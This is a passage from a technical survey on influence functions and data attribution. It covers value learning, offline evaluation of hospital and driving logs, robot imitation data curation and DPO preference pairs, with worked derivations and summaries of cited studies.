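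The influence function for ordinary losses doesn't fit this problem either, because the fixed point is not the minimum of such a loss. If we minimized the squared difference between each value and its target, summed over the six transitions, and let the values inside the targets change too, state 3 would get a value of 5.29, although its three rewards average 6. The lower value brings the targets of the two transitions from state 2 closer together, which reduces the loss. Value learning prevents this by holding the targets fixed during each fit, so information passes only from later states to earlier ones.

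The derivation of the influence function needs only an equation that holds at the end of training, and a fixed point provides one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad g_i(\theta) = \big[q_\theta(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma q_\theta(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))\big]\,\nabla q_\theta(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of half the squared difference with the target held still. Giving one transition $z$ a little extra weight and differentiating, as before, leads to

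$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top A^{-1} g_z(\hat\theta), \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

The matrix $A$ replaces the Hessian. It is generally not symmetric, because each transition makes the value of its state depend on the value of the next state, but not the reverse. Its inverse propagates a change in one state's value back to the states that depend on it. In the example, the formula estimates changes of −1.33, −0.6 and −0.54 for states 3, 2 and 1, each two thirds of the true change. The estimate for the earlier average of four numbers fell short by the same ratio, $(n-1)/n$, but here $n = 3$ because the deleted transition was one of three in its state.

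Algorithms that look for the best policy, such as Q-learning, replace $q(s',\pi(s'))$ in the target with the highest value of any action in the next state. Deleting data can then change which action is best. Where two actions tie for the highest value, the derivative does not exist, and a first-order estimate can't account for the switch.

### One transition in a hospital log

For some estimators, the true change from removing a transition can be computed directly instead of approximated. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) does this for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital might evaluate a treatment rule this way before trying it on patients. The rule stays fixed, so the attribution target is the estimate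 of its value. Gottesman and colleagues remove one transition, measure how much the estimate changes, and flag the transition if the change exceeds their threshold of 5% of the estimate.

Refitting the estimator once for every transition would take too long. Gottesman and colleagues derived shortcuts for two kinds of value estimator. One kind sets the value of a state and action to the average target of all logged transitions within a certain distance. If such an average $\hat q$ covers $N$ transitions, deleting transition $j$ changes it by

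$$\frac{\hat q - (r_j + \gamma \hat q'_j)}{N-1},$$

where $\hat q'_j$ is the estimated value of the next state under the policy. In the three-state example this is $(6-10)/2 = -2$. A matrix that the evaluation has already computed then carries the change back to earlier states. Finding the influence of every transition takes less computing time than the evaluation itself.

The other kind is linear, with $q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$ for a vector of features $\psi$. Write $\psi_j$ for the features of transition $j$, and $\psi'_j$ for those of its next state and the policy's action there. The fixed point solves

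$$Cw = \sum_i r_i\psi_i, \qquad C = \sum_i \psi_i(\psi_i - \gamma\psi'_i)^\top.$$

Deleting a transition removes one term from $C$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity, updates the inverse without computing it again. Gottesman and colleagues apply the formula twice. Combining the two steps gives

$$w_{-j} - w = \frac{q_j - r_j - \gamma q'_j}{1 - (\psi_j - \gamma\psi'_j)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j}\; C^{-1}\psi_j.$$

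The numerator is the gap between the transition's value and its target, so a transition that the estimator fits exactly has no influence. Without the denominator, the formula gives the first-order estimate from earlier in the derivation. In the example, dividing by the denominator of 2/3 corrects that estimate from −1.33 to −2. A neural network has no comparable formula because its features change as it trains.

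The influence of a transition depends on how many others resemble it and on what follows it. Gottesman and colleagues showed this in a simulated navigation task, where transitions in sparsely covered regions had much more influence than those in dense regions, unless they led nowhere near a reward. They also found that influential transitions often form a chain, in which removing any one has the same effect as removing them all. If five transitions are the only recorded route to a reward, deleting any of them removes the whole reward from the starting state's value, so the five individual effects add up to five times the effect of deleting the whole chain. In value learning, adding up individual scores can therefore overestimate a group's effect. It can also underestimate the effect of a group of near-copies, because deleting one changes little while the others remain.

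A high influence score doesn't show whether a transition is wrong. Gottesman and colleagues used a simulator of tumour growth to evaluate a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops it until month 30. When data were plentiful, no transition crossed the influence threshold and the evaluation error was below 1%. With less data, the error was 38%, and an influential sequence ended at a point where the log had no similar transitions to continue from. A program can detect such a dead end without human help. In two further cases, it flagged influential transitions that did have similar transitions in the log. In one, the flagged transitions were typical of the treatment and the error was 8%. In the other, they came from atypical patients and the error was 23%. Only someone who knows how patients normally respond can tell these two cases apart.

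Gottesman and colleagues then worked with an intensive-care doctor on real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation log contained 6,863 transitions from 346 hospital stays. The actions were combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In each state, the evaluated policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states. Six of the logged transitions crossed the threshold.

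One flagged transition had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, but nobody treated it, and the readings before and after were normal. The doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. In another flagged transition, a patient deteriorated but received treatment only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected each problem and repeated the analysis, the transition's influence fell below the threshold. The policy's true value is unknown, so we can't tell whether the corrections made the estimate more accurate, but they reduced its dependence on two records that the doctor had good reason to distrust.

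Influence also depends on the algorithm. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three versions of importance weighting to the same simulated cancer data, the five most influential trajectories differed for each version. An engineer who switches algorithms therefore has to recompute the influences, even if the log is the same.

### Retraining without a cluster

Knowing which data influenced a value estimate doesn't explain why an agent chose a particular action. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) retrained the agent to trace its actions to trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. Ideally they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the agent's action in a given state, but there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

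They therefore group the trajectories. A sequence model converts each trajectory into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. For each cluster, they train a new policy on the remaining data, keeping the algorithm, initial weights and other settings the same. To explain an action, they look for the clusters whose removal changes it most. If several qualify, they choose the one whose removal least changes a vector summarizing the whole dataset. Because each new policy learns from scratch, retraining recomputes every target, so it includes the backward spread of values.

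The experiments covered a small grid world with lava and goals, the submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In the grid world, Deshmukh and colleagues divided 60 trajectories into ten clusters. They attributed one decision, a move to the right, to three trajectories, two of which lay far from the agent's position. Distant experience can matter when values pass backwards from state to state, but a method that looked only for similar situations would be unlikely to select it.

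The Seaquest results are harder to interpret because removing any one of the eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states. These changes do little to distinguish the clusters, so the attribution depends mostly on the dataset summary. The reported frequencies are consistent with this, since the method generally chose the clusters whose removal altered the summary least. Retraining after removing random groups of the same size would show how many actions change regardless of what is in the group.

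The Seaquest results also differ sharply depending on whether the attribution target is a single action or the policy's estimated value at the start of the game. The original policy had an estimated value of 86.0. Removing one cluster reduced this to 3.0, but the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster. It attributed 57% of decisions to two other clusters combined, and removing either of those slightly raised the estimated value, to 87.3 or 89.2. These two increases contradict the paper's statement that the original policy matched or exceeded all the others. The results also show that it is unsafe to use explanations of single actions to decide which data an agent needs to perform well.

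Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world to choose the trajectory that best explained an action. Their choices matched the method's 70% of the time. Such agreement shows that people find an explanation plausible, but only retraining can show whether the trajectories affected the action.

Two groups tried to reproduce this work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, rebuilt most of the environments because the original code covered only the grid world. They found partial support for the claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value of the initial state, that trajectories in a cluster share high-level patterns, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the responsible trajectories, because the original human study was too limited.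 Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more positive about the method as a whole, but participants in their larger human study found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

One reason may be that a long trajectory contains several behaviours. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divide trajectories into shorter segments, such as crossing lava or approaching a goal, and train a separate model to imitate each type of behaviour. They attribute an action to the behaviour whose model makes the most similar choice. This gives a more specific explanation, but because the method measures resemblance and never removes any data, it can't show that the agent would have acted differently without those segments.

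### Replaying a driving log

Researchers can compute the exact effect of deleting any record if the agent is simple enough. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The agent uses Q-learning and stores its values in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Seven features describe the state, including the car's speed and lane position, and the agent chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals.

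The agent explored the road itself, with demonstrations and occasional interventions from a rule-based teacher, so this is not strictly offline reinforcement learning. The log became fixed data only after training, when Irfan and colleagues began to replay it. They saved every update with its step size, so they could repeat the updates in order from the same initial table and reproduce the trained table exactly. If they leave out an update, the replay recalculates all later targets from the altered table.

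They studied the effect of what they call bad experiences, which are updates that involve a safety or task event such as a collision, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. One replay omitted these updates altogether. Another kept them but removed the penalty from their rewards, so that the agent still learned where each action had led. Training had six stages, each starting from the table of the one before, and the replays changed only the updates of one stage at a time. The table shows how many of 40 test starts ended at the goal:

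| Stage | All updates | Bad experiences omitted | Only the penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The full task was a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. When trained with all the updates, the car reached the goal from 33 starts. It never reached the goal when either the bad experiences or just their penalties were removed. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the experiences. A record of driving straight off the road still includes a reward for the distance covered, so without its penalty it can raise the estimated value of that action. In a small cliff-walking problem, removing the experiences did more damage. Full training lowered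 the value of stepping over the edge from 0 to −109, but without the bad experiences it stayed at 0 and the agent kept walking off the cliff. Removing only the penalties left the agent's first move unchanged.

Neither replay made a significant difference in three of the six driving stages. In the full-task stage, some of the effect may come from how many updates were changed rather than which ones they were. Bad experiences made up 75,614 of the 344,627 updates in that stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not test changing the same number of ordinary updates.

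The tests of individual decisions involve much smaller changes. Irfan and colleagues looked at runs in which the original agent succeeded and an altered agent failed, and found a decision shortly before each failure on which the two agents disagreed. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that, if removed or stripped of their penalties, would change the original agent's choice. For 46 of the 47 distinct decisions, changing such a group made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience.

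One such decision was to steer left and brake instead of driving straight with the throttle on. The original agent rated steering left 6.14 higher. In training episode 435, driving straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. Without the update from that transition, the agent rated driving straight 1.49 higher. With the update but without its penalty, it still rated steering left 0.48 higher. Including the transition without its penalty therefore shifted the preference by 1.97 towards steering left, and adding the penalty shifted it by another 5.66.

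In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were earlier attempts at the failing action in the same state. In 15 others, they came from the state that action leads to, so they affected the decision through the value targets, as in the three-state example. The search covered only the disputed state and the states the two agents' actions lead to, so it could have missed a smaller group further along the road.

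Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed a decision, but this is a weak test for a table, where most updates affect unrelated entries. A harder test removed ordinary experiences of the failing action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so some decisions depended on more than the bad experiences. Many of the agent's choices were also close to ties. The median gap between the two best actions on the full task was 0.009, small enough for a single update to easily reverse the agent's preference.

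To test whether the decisions mattered for driving, Irfan and colleagues let a failing agent drive up to the disputed decision and then gave control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, and in none of them when the researchers had removed the responsible experiences from its log. In the other six, the car was already too close to leaving the road for the original agent to recover.

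This is fixed-log replay, so it does not model how deleting an experience would have changed the agent's exploration. If the agent had not learned in episode 435 that driving straight took it off the road, it would probably have driven straight again and received the penalty then. Because the replay omits that later attempt, it can make an experience appear indispensable when the agent would soon have had a similar one. In the earlier two-armed example, the change in later data added to the effect of the deletion, but here it would probably offset that effect.

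### Fixed demonstrations, moving robots

Robots often learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and the policy learns to predict their actions through ordinary supervised training, without rewards. The dataset is fixed and the loss has a Hessian, so the standard influence function applies. But low prediction error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee the robot will complete the task, because a small error can take it into states the demonstrators never visited. Measuring success requires running the robot, and the result then depends on the policy.

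Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use the policy's expected return as the attribution target. Let $\tau$ be one run of the robot and $R(\tau)$ its return, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the run under the policy. The influence function needs the gradient of $J$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla\log p_\theta$, this gradient is an average over runs:

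$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a run is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The environment's terms, which nobody knows for a real robot, therefore have zero gradient:

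$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]$$

This is the identity behind REINFORCE, the algorithm in the two-armed example. Now consider a demonstration $\xi$ with loss $\ell(\xi,\theta)$, one of $n$ in the dataset. By the usual formula, deleting it changes the log-probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ by about

$$I_\xi(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi,\theta).$$

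Putting the gradient of the return into the same formula gives

$$J(\theta_{-\xi}) - J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} I_\xi(s,a)\Big].$$

The influence of a demonstration on success is thus a sum of its influences on the actions the robot took, weighted by how each run turned out. Suppose 10 of 25 runs succeed, and deleting a demonstration would lower the total log-probability of the actions by 0.02 in each successful run and 0.05 in each failed run. The estimated change in return is $(10 \times (-0.02) + 15 \times 0.05)/25 = 0.022$. The demonstration makes the actions in both kinds of run more likely, but it has a larger effect on the failed runs, so removing it should help.

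Agia and colleagues made several approximations to apply this formula in practice. They worked mainly with diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The log-probabilities of these policies are difficult to compute, so they replaced both the log-probability and the training loss with the squared size of the network's noise prediction. They computed the influences with TRAK on one trained model, and estimated the average over runs from 100 rollouts in simulation or 25 on a real robot. They assessed the scores by retraining on the demonstrations that ranked best. This tests whether the ranking is useful, but doesn't measure how accurately the scores predict each change in return.

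On a real robot arm, Agia and colleagues designed three tasks in which different faults in the data caused the failures:

- In the first, the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight, and the demonstrations varied in quality. Curation raised the success rate by 38% on average.
- In the second, it had to move a box under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the box and one third picked it up first. The researchers then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time, while policies trained on the curated data succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.
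- In the third, the robot pulled a book from a shelf. It had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, which made any book stacked on top fall. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

Each of these rates comes from only 25 runs, but the largest differences are too big to be due to chance. Methods that select demonstrations for their apparent quality did badly on the second and third tasks. They favoured the smooth, consistent demonstrations, which in these tasks taught the wrong strategy.

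The derivation also does not explain the useful ranking in the box task. If a policy fails on every run, small changes to its parameters leave its return at −1, so the gradient of the return is zero. In the formula, the gradients of the log-probabilities cancel on average. The exact identity would therefore give every demonstration a score of zero. The ranking probably came from the substitute for the log-probability. Its gradients need not cancel, and it could still identify the demonstrations that had most affected the failing behaviour.

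In simulation, the benefit depended on the task. On a difficult two-arm task, a variant that combined the influence scores with a measure of demonstration quality outperformed the published diffusion policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On a simple lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough. But on a task of medium difficulty, removing almost any of the demonstrations, including those that human raters had judged low-quality, made the policy worse.

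The scores required fairly few rollouts, because choosing demonstrations takes only a rough ranking. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on the two easier simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on the two-armed task. Some of what the scores identified also applied beyond one policy, since data that Agia and colleagues curated with diffusion policies improved π0, a much larger robot model with broad prior training, on the rope and box tasks.

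CUPID shows that the attribution target can depend on the policy even when the training data does not. A changed policy would visit different states and succeed at a different rate, and the gradient of the return accounts for both to first order. The rollouts used to estimate that gradient come from the finished policy and are not used to train it. Deleting a demonstration doesn't change the others, so the only new part of the influence function is the gradient of the target. Hu and colleagues also use a return-based target in PPO, but they measure the policy's performance on the same rollouts they use to train it.

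## How is the influence of one preference pair computed in DPO?

DPO has a fixed dataset and an ordinary loss, without value targets that move during training. The influence function for supervised learning therefore applies once we have the gradient for a single preference pair. That gradient is simple, but the influence function assumes that the loss has a minimum, and the DPO loss often has none.

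### From a preference to a loss

A preference pair records only which of two responses a rater chose. To turn that choice into a loss, DPO uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every response a hidden reward and sets the probability of choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ to $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that set the policy's probabilities in the two-armed example.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy should earn a high reward, but it pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

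$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute for a language model. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the *margin*,

$$m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

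where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference policy.

The loss of the pair is $L = -\log\sigma(m)$, which falls as the margin rises.

The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. Training normally starts from the reference policy, so every margin starts at 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 4 means the log-odds have moved by 40. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this happens if each token of the chosen response becomes about 10.5% more likely and each token of the rejected response becomes about 9.5% less likely.

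In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which response the rater chose. They point out that a positive margin doesn't mean the policy is more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, because the margin only compares the policy with the reference. Both responses can lose probability while the margin grows. An investigator therefore has to decide whether the attribution target is a margin or the probability of a response, since a preference pair can raise one and lower the other.

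### The gradient of one pair

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The reference policy is fixed, so it adds nothing to the gradient of the margin. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L(z) = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,d, \qquad d = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The vector $d$ points in the direction that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The factor in front of it is the pair's weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair at margin 0 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair at margin 4 has a weight of about 0.0018. The second weight is smaller because the model already strongly favours the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

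Because $d$ is a difference, whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel. For example, a simple policy's log-probabilities might depend on how often a response mentions goblins. If the margins are equal, a pair with three mentions in the chosen response and two in the rejected one pushes this policy towards goblins as much as a pair with one mention in the chosen response and none in the rejected one. A word search that counts mentions in the chosen responses would rank the first pair higher.

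Putting the gradient into the influence function gives

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx -\frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} d.$$

If the target $f$ is the DPO loss on a validation pair, its gradient also contains a weight, which is small when the model already ranks that pair correctly. Every training pair then gets a small influence score for a behaviour that the model has learned thoroughly. Using a log-probability or a margin as the target avoids this problem, because its gradient has no such weight.

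### Deleting a pair or swapping its labels

Raters make mistakes, so it is natural to ask what would have happened if a rater had chosen the other response. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of both $m$ and $d$. The pair's gradient changes from $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))\,d$ to $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d$, and the difference is

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d + \beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,d = \beta\,d.$$

The margin has dropped out. Deleting a pair removes only its current gradient, which may be tiny, but swapping its labels always changes the gradient by the full $\beta d$:

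| Margin | Size of change from deletion, in units of $d$ | Size of change from swapping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0982 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.1 | 55.6 |

To first order, swapping a pair's labels changes the parameters $1 + e^m$ times as much as deleting the pair. Swapping therefore has a much larger effect than deletion when the model has learned the pair well. Such a pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but with its labels reversed the model gets it badly wrong, so it contributes with nearly full weight. For a pair that the model still ranks against its label, deletion has almost as large an effect as swapping.

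### When the loss has no minimum

The derivation of the influence function assumed a strictly convex loss with one minimum. DPO comes closest to this for a *log-linear* policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalizing term. That term cancels within a pair, so $d$ is just the difference between the two responses' features. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the gradient of the margin then doesn't depend on the parameters. The curvature that one pair contributes, which *TPO* (2026) also derives, is

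$$\nabla^2 L(z) = \beta^2\,\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))\,d\,d^\top.$$

This is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex. But a pair adds curvature only along its own $d$. If the policy has more parameters than there are pairs, the loss is flat in some directions and $H$ has no inverse. *Robust LLM Alignment* therefore proves strong convexity only for distances measured along directions that the data cover. For other policies, including all neural language models, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the Hessian contains a further term and the loss is generally non-convex. That term comes from the curvature of the log-probabilities and can be negative.

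Even a convex loss may have no minimum. Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and nine choose A. Let $\theta$ be the margin of A over B. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\theta) = 0.9$, which gives $\theta = 2.20$. The influence function predicts that deleting the one vote for B will raise $\theta$ by 1.0. But the nine remaining votes all agree, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, and $\theta$ has no finite optimum.

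Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this a central criticism of DPO. When one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a loss, IPO, whose optimum stays finite. They also argued that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem in practice, because the reward model underfits the preferences and its rewards stay moderate.

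Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair of responses, so no other label contradicts it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved that if no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter, all the margins grow without limit. Changing $\beta$ can slow this growth but can't prevent it. The loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero, provided the chosen ones keep some probability, however little. The policy may therefore put nearly all its probability on responses that nobody rated.

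Disagreement in the data can keep the optimum finite. Wills and colleagues show that the margins around any three responses must add up to zero. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three margins can't all be positive, and DPO's loss is lowest when all three are zero. Deleting any one pair removes the contradiction and lets the other two margins grow without bound.

### Attributing a run that stopped

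Real DPO runs make a set number of passes through the data, often one to three, and stop while the margins are still growing. Deleting a pair therefore changes the final weights, and the effect of the deletion depends on how long the run is.

Two cases show how the estimates behave. In both, a log-linear policy trains with very small gradient steps until the margin between the two responses in a particular pair reaches 4. In the first case, the pair is one of ten identical copies. In the second, it is unlike any other pair, so no other pair affects its margin. The table gives the effect on this margin of deleting the pair or swapping its labels. Every rerun lasts as long as the original, and the other pairs keep the same weight in each update.

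| Pair | Deletion: actual | Deletion: influence function | Deletion: TracIn | Swap: actual | Swap: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten copies | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −1.81 | −5.66 |
| Unlike any other | −4.00 | −1.02 | −4.00 | −8.00 | −56.6 |

For the copied pair, the influence function estimates the effect of deleting one copy almost correctly, because the Hessian includes the nine other copies, which would make up most of the loss. TracIn divides the margin's total growth of 4 equally among the ten copies, which overstates the effect of deleting one. For the unique pair, TracIn is exact, because only that pair moved the margin. The influence function uses the slope and curvature at the end of training, where the loss is almost flat, and these give little information about how the margin grew from 0 to 4.

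The effect of swapping is about 17 times that of deletion for the copied pair and 2 times for the unique one, both well below the first-order figure of 55.6. A well-learned pair has a small gradient at the end of training either because the model learned the preference from other pairs or because it learned it from that pair itself, and the gradient alone doesn't show which.

The deletion's effect also depends on how the engineer implements it. If the rerun averages the loss over the nine remaining copies and takes the same number of steps, every update is identical to the original one, so the deletion has no effect.

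### Ranking pairs without the curvature

The Hessian distinguishes the copied pair from the unique one. If the identity matrix replaces it, both pairs get the same score for their effect on their own margin, provided their vectors $d$ are equally long, even though the actual effects of deleting them differ by a factor of 37. Researchers often use the identity matrix anyway because estimating the curvature of a language model takes so much computing time.

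Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used this shortcut. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses of several language models. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five passes through the training set. After each pass, they scored every training pair by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of the validation pairs. A positive score suggests training on the pair reduces the validation loss. They then divided the pairs into three equal groups by score and continued training on one group at a time.

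Training on the lowest-scoring group raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. With the highest-scoring group, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. A few margins grew a lot while many others shrank. The middle group worked best, and the test loss fell steadily.

Zhang and colleagues blame the validation set for the poor result of the high-scoring pairs. Preferences are subjective, so the validation gradient is only a noisy guide to what people want. But random noise would normally shrink the advantage of the high-scoring pairs, not make them worse than the middle ones. Another possible reason is that each score describes one very small step from a checkpoint, while the experiment took many steps on a third of the data. If the high-scoring pairs mostly push the model in the same direction, training on them alone can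 move it too far that way.

The middle group also contains pairs with scores near zero, including pairs the model has already learned. Each of these pairs may hardly matter alone, but they may still matter together. In the example with ten copies, deleting one lowers the margin by 0.11 and deleting all ten lowers it by 4. The experiment shows which groups are useful for further training, but it doesn't measure how well the scores estimate leave-one-out effects, because nobody deleted a pair and retrained.

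Scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took 9 hours and 58 minutes on one H100 GPU. About four hours of this went on the validation gradient and the rest on the training pairs, at roughly 4.4 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need no gradients:

- *Loss difference* trains a second model on the validation set and subtracts its loss on a training pair from the current model's loss. If the second model were one small gradient step away from the current one, this difference would be proportional to the dot product.
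- *Implicit reward margin* is simply the pair's margin $m$ under the current model.

Computing both the loss difference and the margin took about five minutes, not counting the time to train the second model. Early in training, both correlated well with the gradient scores, at 0.77 for the loss difference on the Qwen model and 0.67 for the margin on the Llama model. The margin's correlation is probably positive, even though a pair's weight falls as its margin rises, because pairs with a negative margin often have gradients that point against the validation gradient, which makes their scores negative too. Once the model has fitted the training pairs, including those that conflict with the validation set, the margin no longer distinguishes the conflicting pairs from the rest. By the fifth pass, its correlation on the Llama model had fallen to 0.06.

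Zhang and colleagues combined the two substitutes by keeping only the pairs in the middle range of both. They tested this rule on a larger set of 48,908 training pairs, using a separate language model to judge the results. After training on the selected 64% of the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B gave responses to UltraFeedback prompts that beat those of the model before DPO in 84.0% of comparisons. The win rate was 77.6% with all the pairs, 74.8% with a random 64%, and 82.7% when an external reward model selected the pairs. On Pythia-410M, which is small enough for the gradient scores to be practical, selecting pairs by those scores gave a win rate of 85.4%, compared with 86.1% for the substitutes.

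The selected pairs differed between models, but they overlapped more between two Pythia models than between models from different families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, so the same pair can help one model and harm another. We would expect this from the influence formula, because the margin, gradients and curvature all depend on the model and its stage of training. Pair scores from one model may therefore be a poor guide for cleaning another model's data.

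It is uncertain whether including the curvature would improve such rankings in practice. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared rankings with and without it on a reward model, which learns from preference pairs with the same logistic loss. They used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and trained only added weights, about 0.12% of a one-billion-parameter model, to make it possible to estimate the inverse Hessian. Removing the 10% of pairs that the influence function ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. When the ranking left out the curvature, removing the pairs ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing pairs at random.

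Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model to chance, while removing the top 30% by the influence function left its accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss curves more sharply around harmful pairs. However, they also report that the two methods ranked mostly the same pairs as worst and almost entirely different pairs as best, which is hard to reconcile with their different success at finding harmful pairs. These results come from one small dataset, so they can't settle the question.

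### The same pairs under PPO

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) was an early attempt to trace the effects of both DPO and PPO to preference data, and it had to treat the two methods differently. Li and colleagues trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. On average, training with human preferences made the models better at recognizing immoral actions, but also less truthful and more likely to agree with stereotypes and reveal private information. The researchers wanted to know which training examples were responsible for these changes.

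For each of these traits, they paired a model's responses from before a training stage with its responses from after it, so that the attribution target captured what the stage had changed. They estimated influence with DataInf, which avoids inverting the full Hessian by averaging the inverses of much simpler matrices, one for each training example. For DPO, they could use the loss of a preference pair directly in DataInf, because it is a function of the policy's own parameters.

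PPO offers no such gradient, because the preference pairs never appear in its loss and affect the policy only through the reward model. Li and colleagues therefore computed the influence of each pair on the reward model, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big),$$

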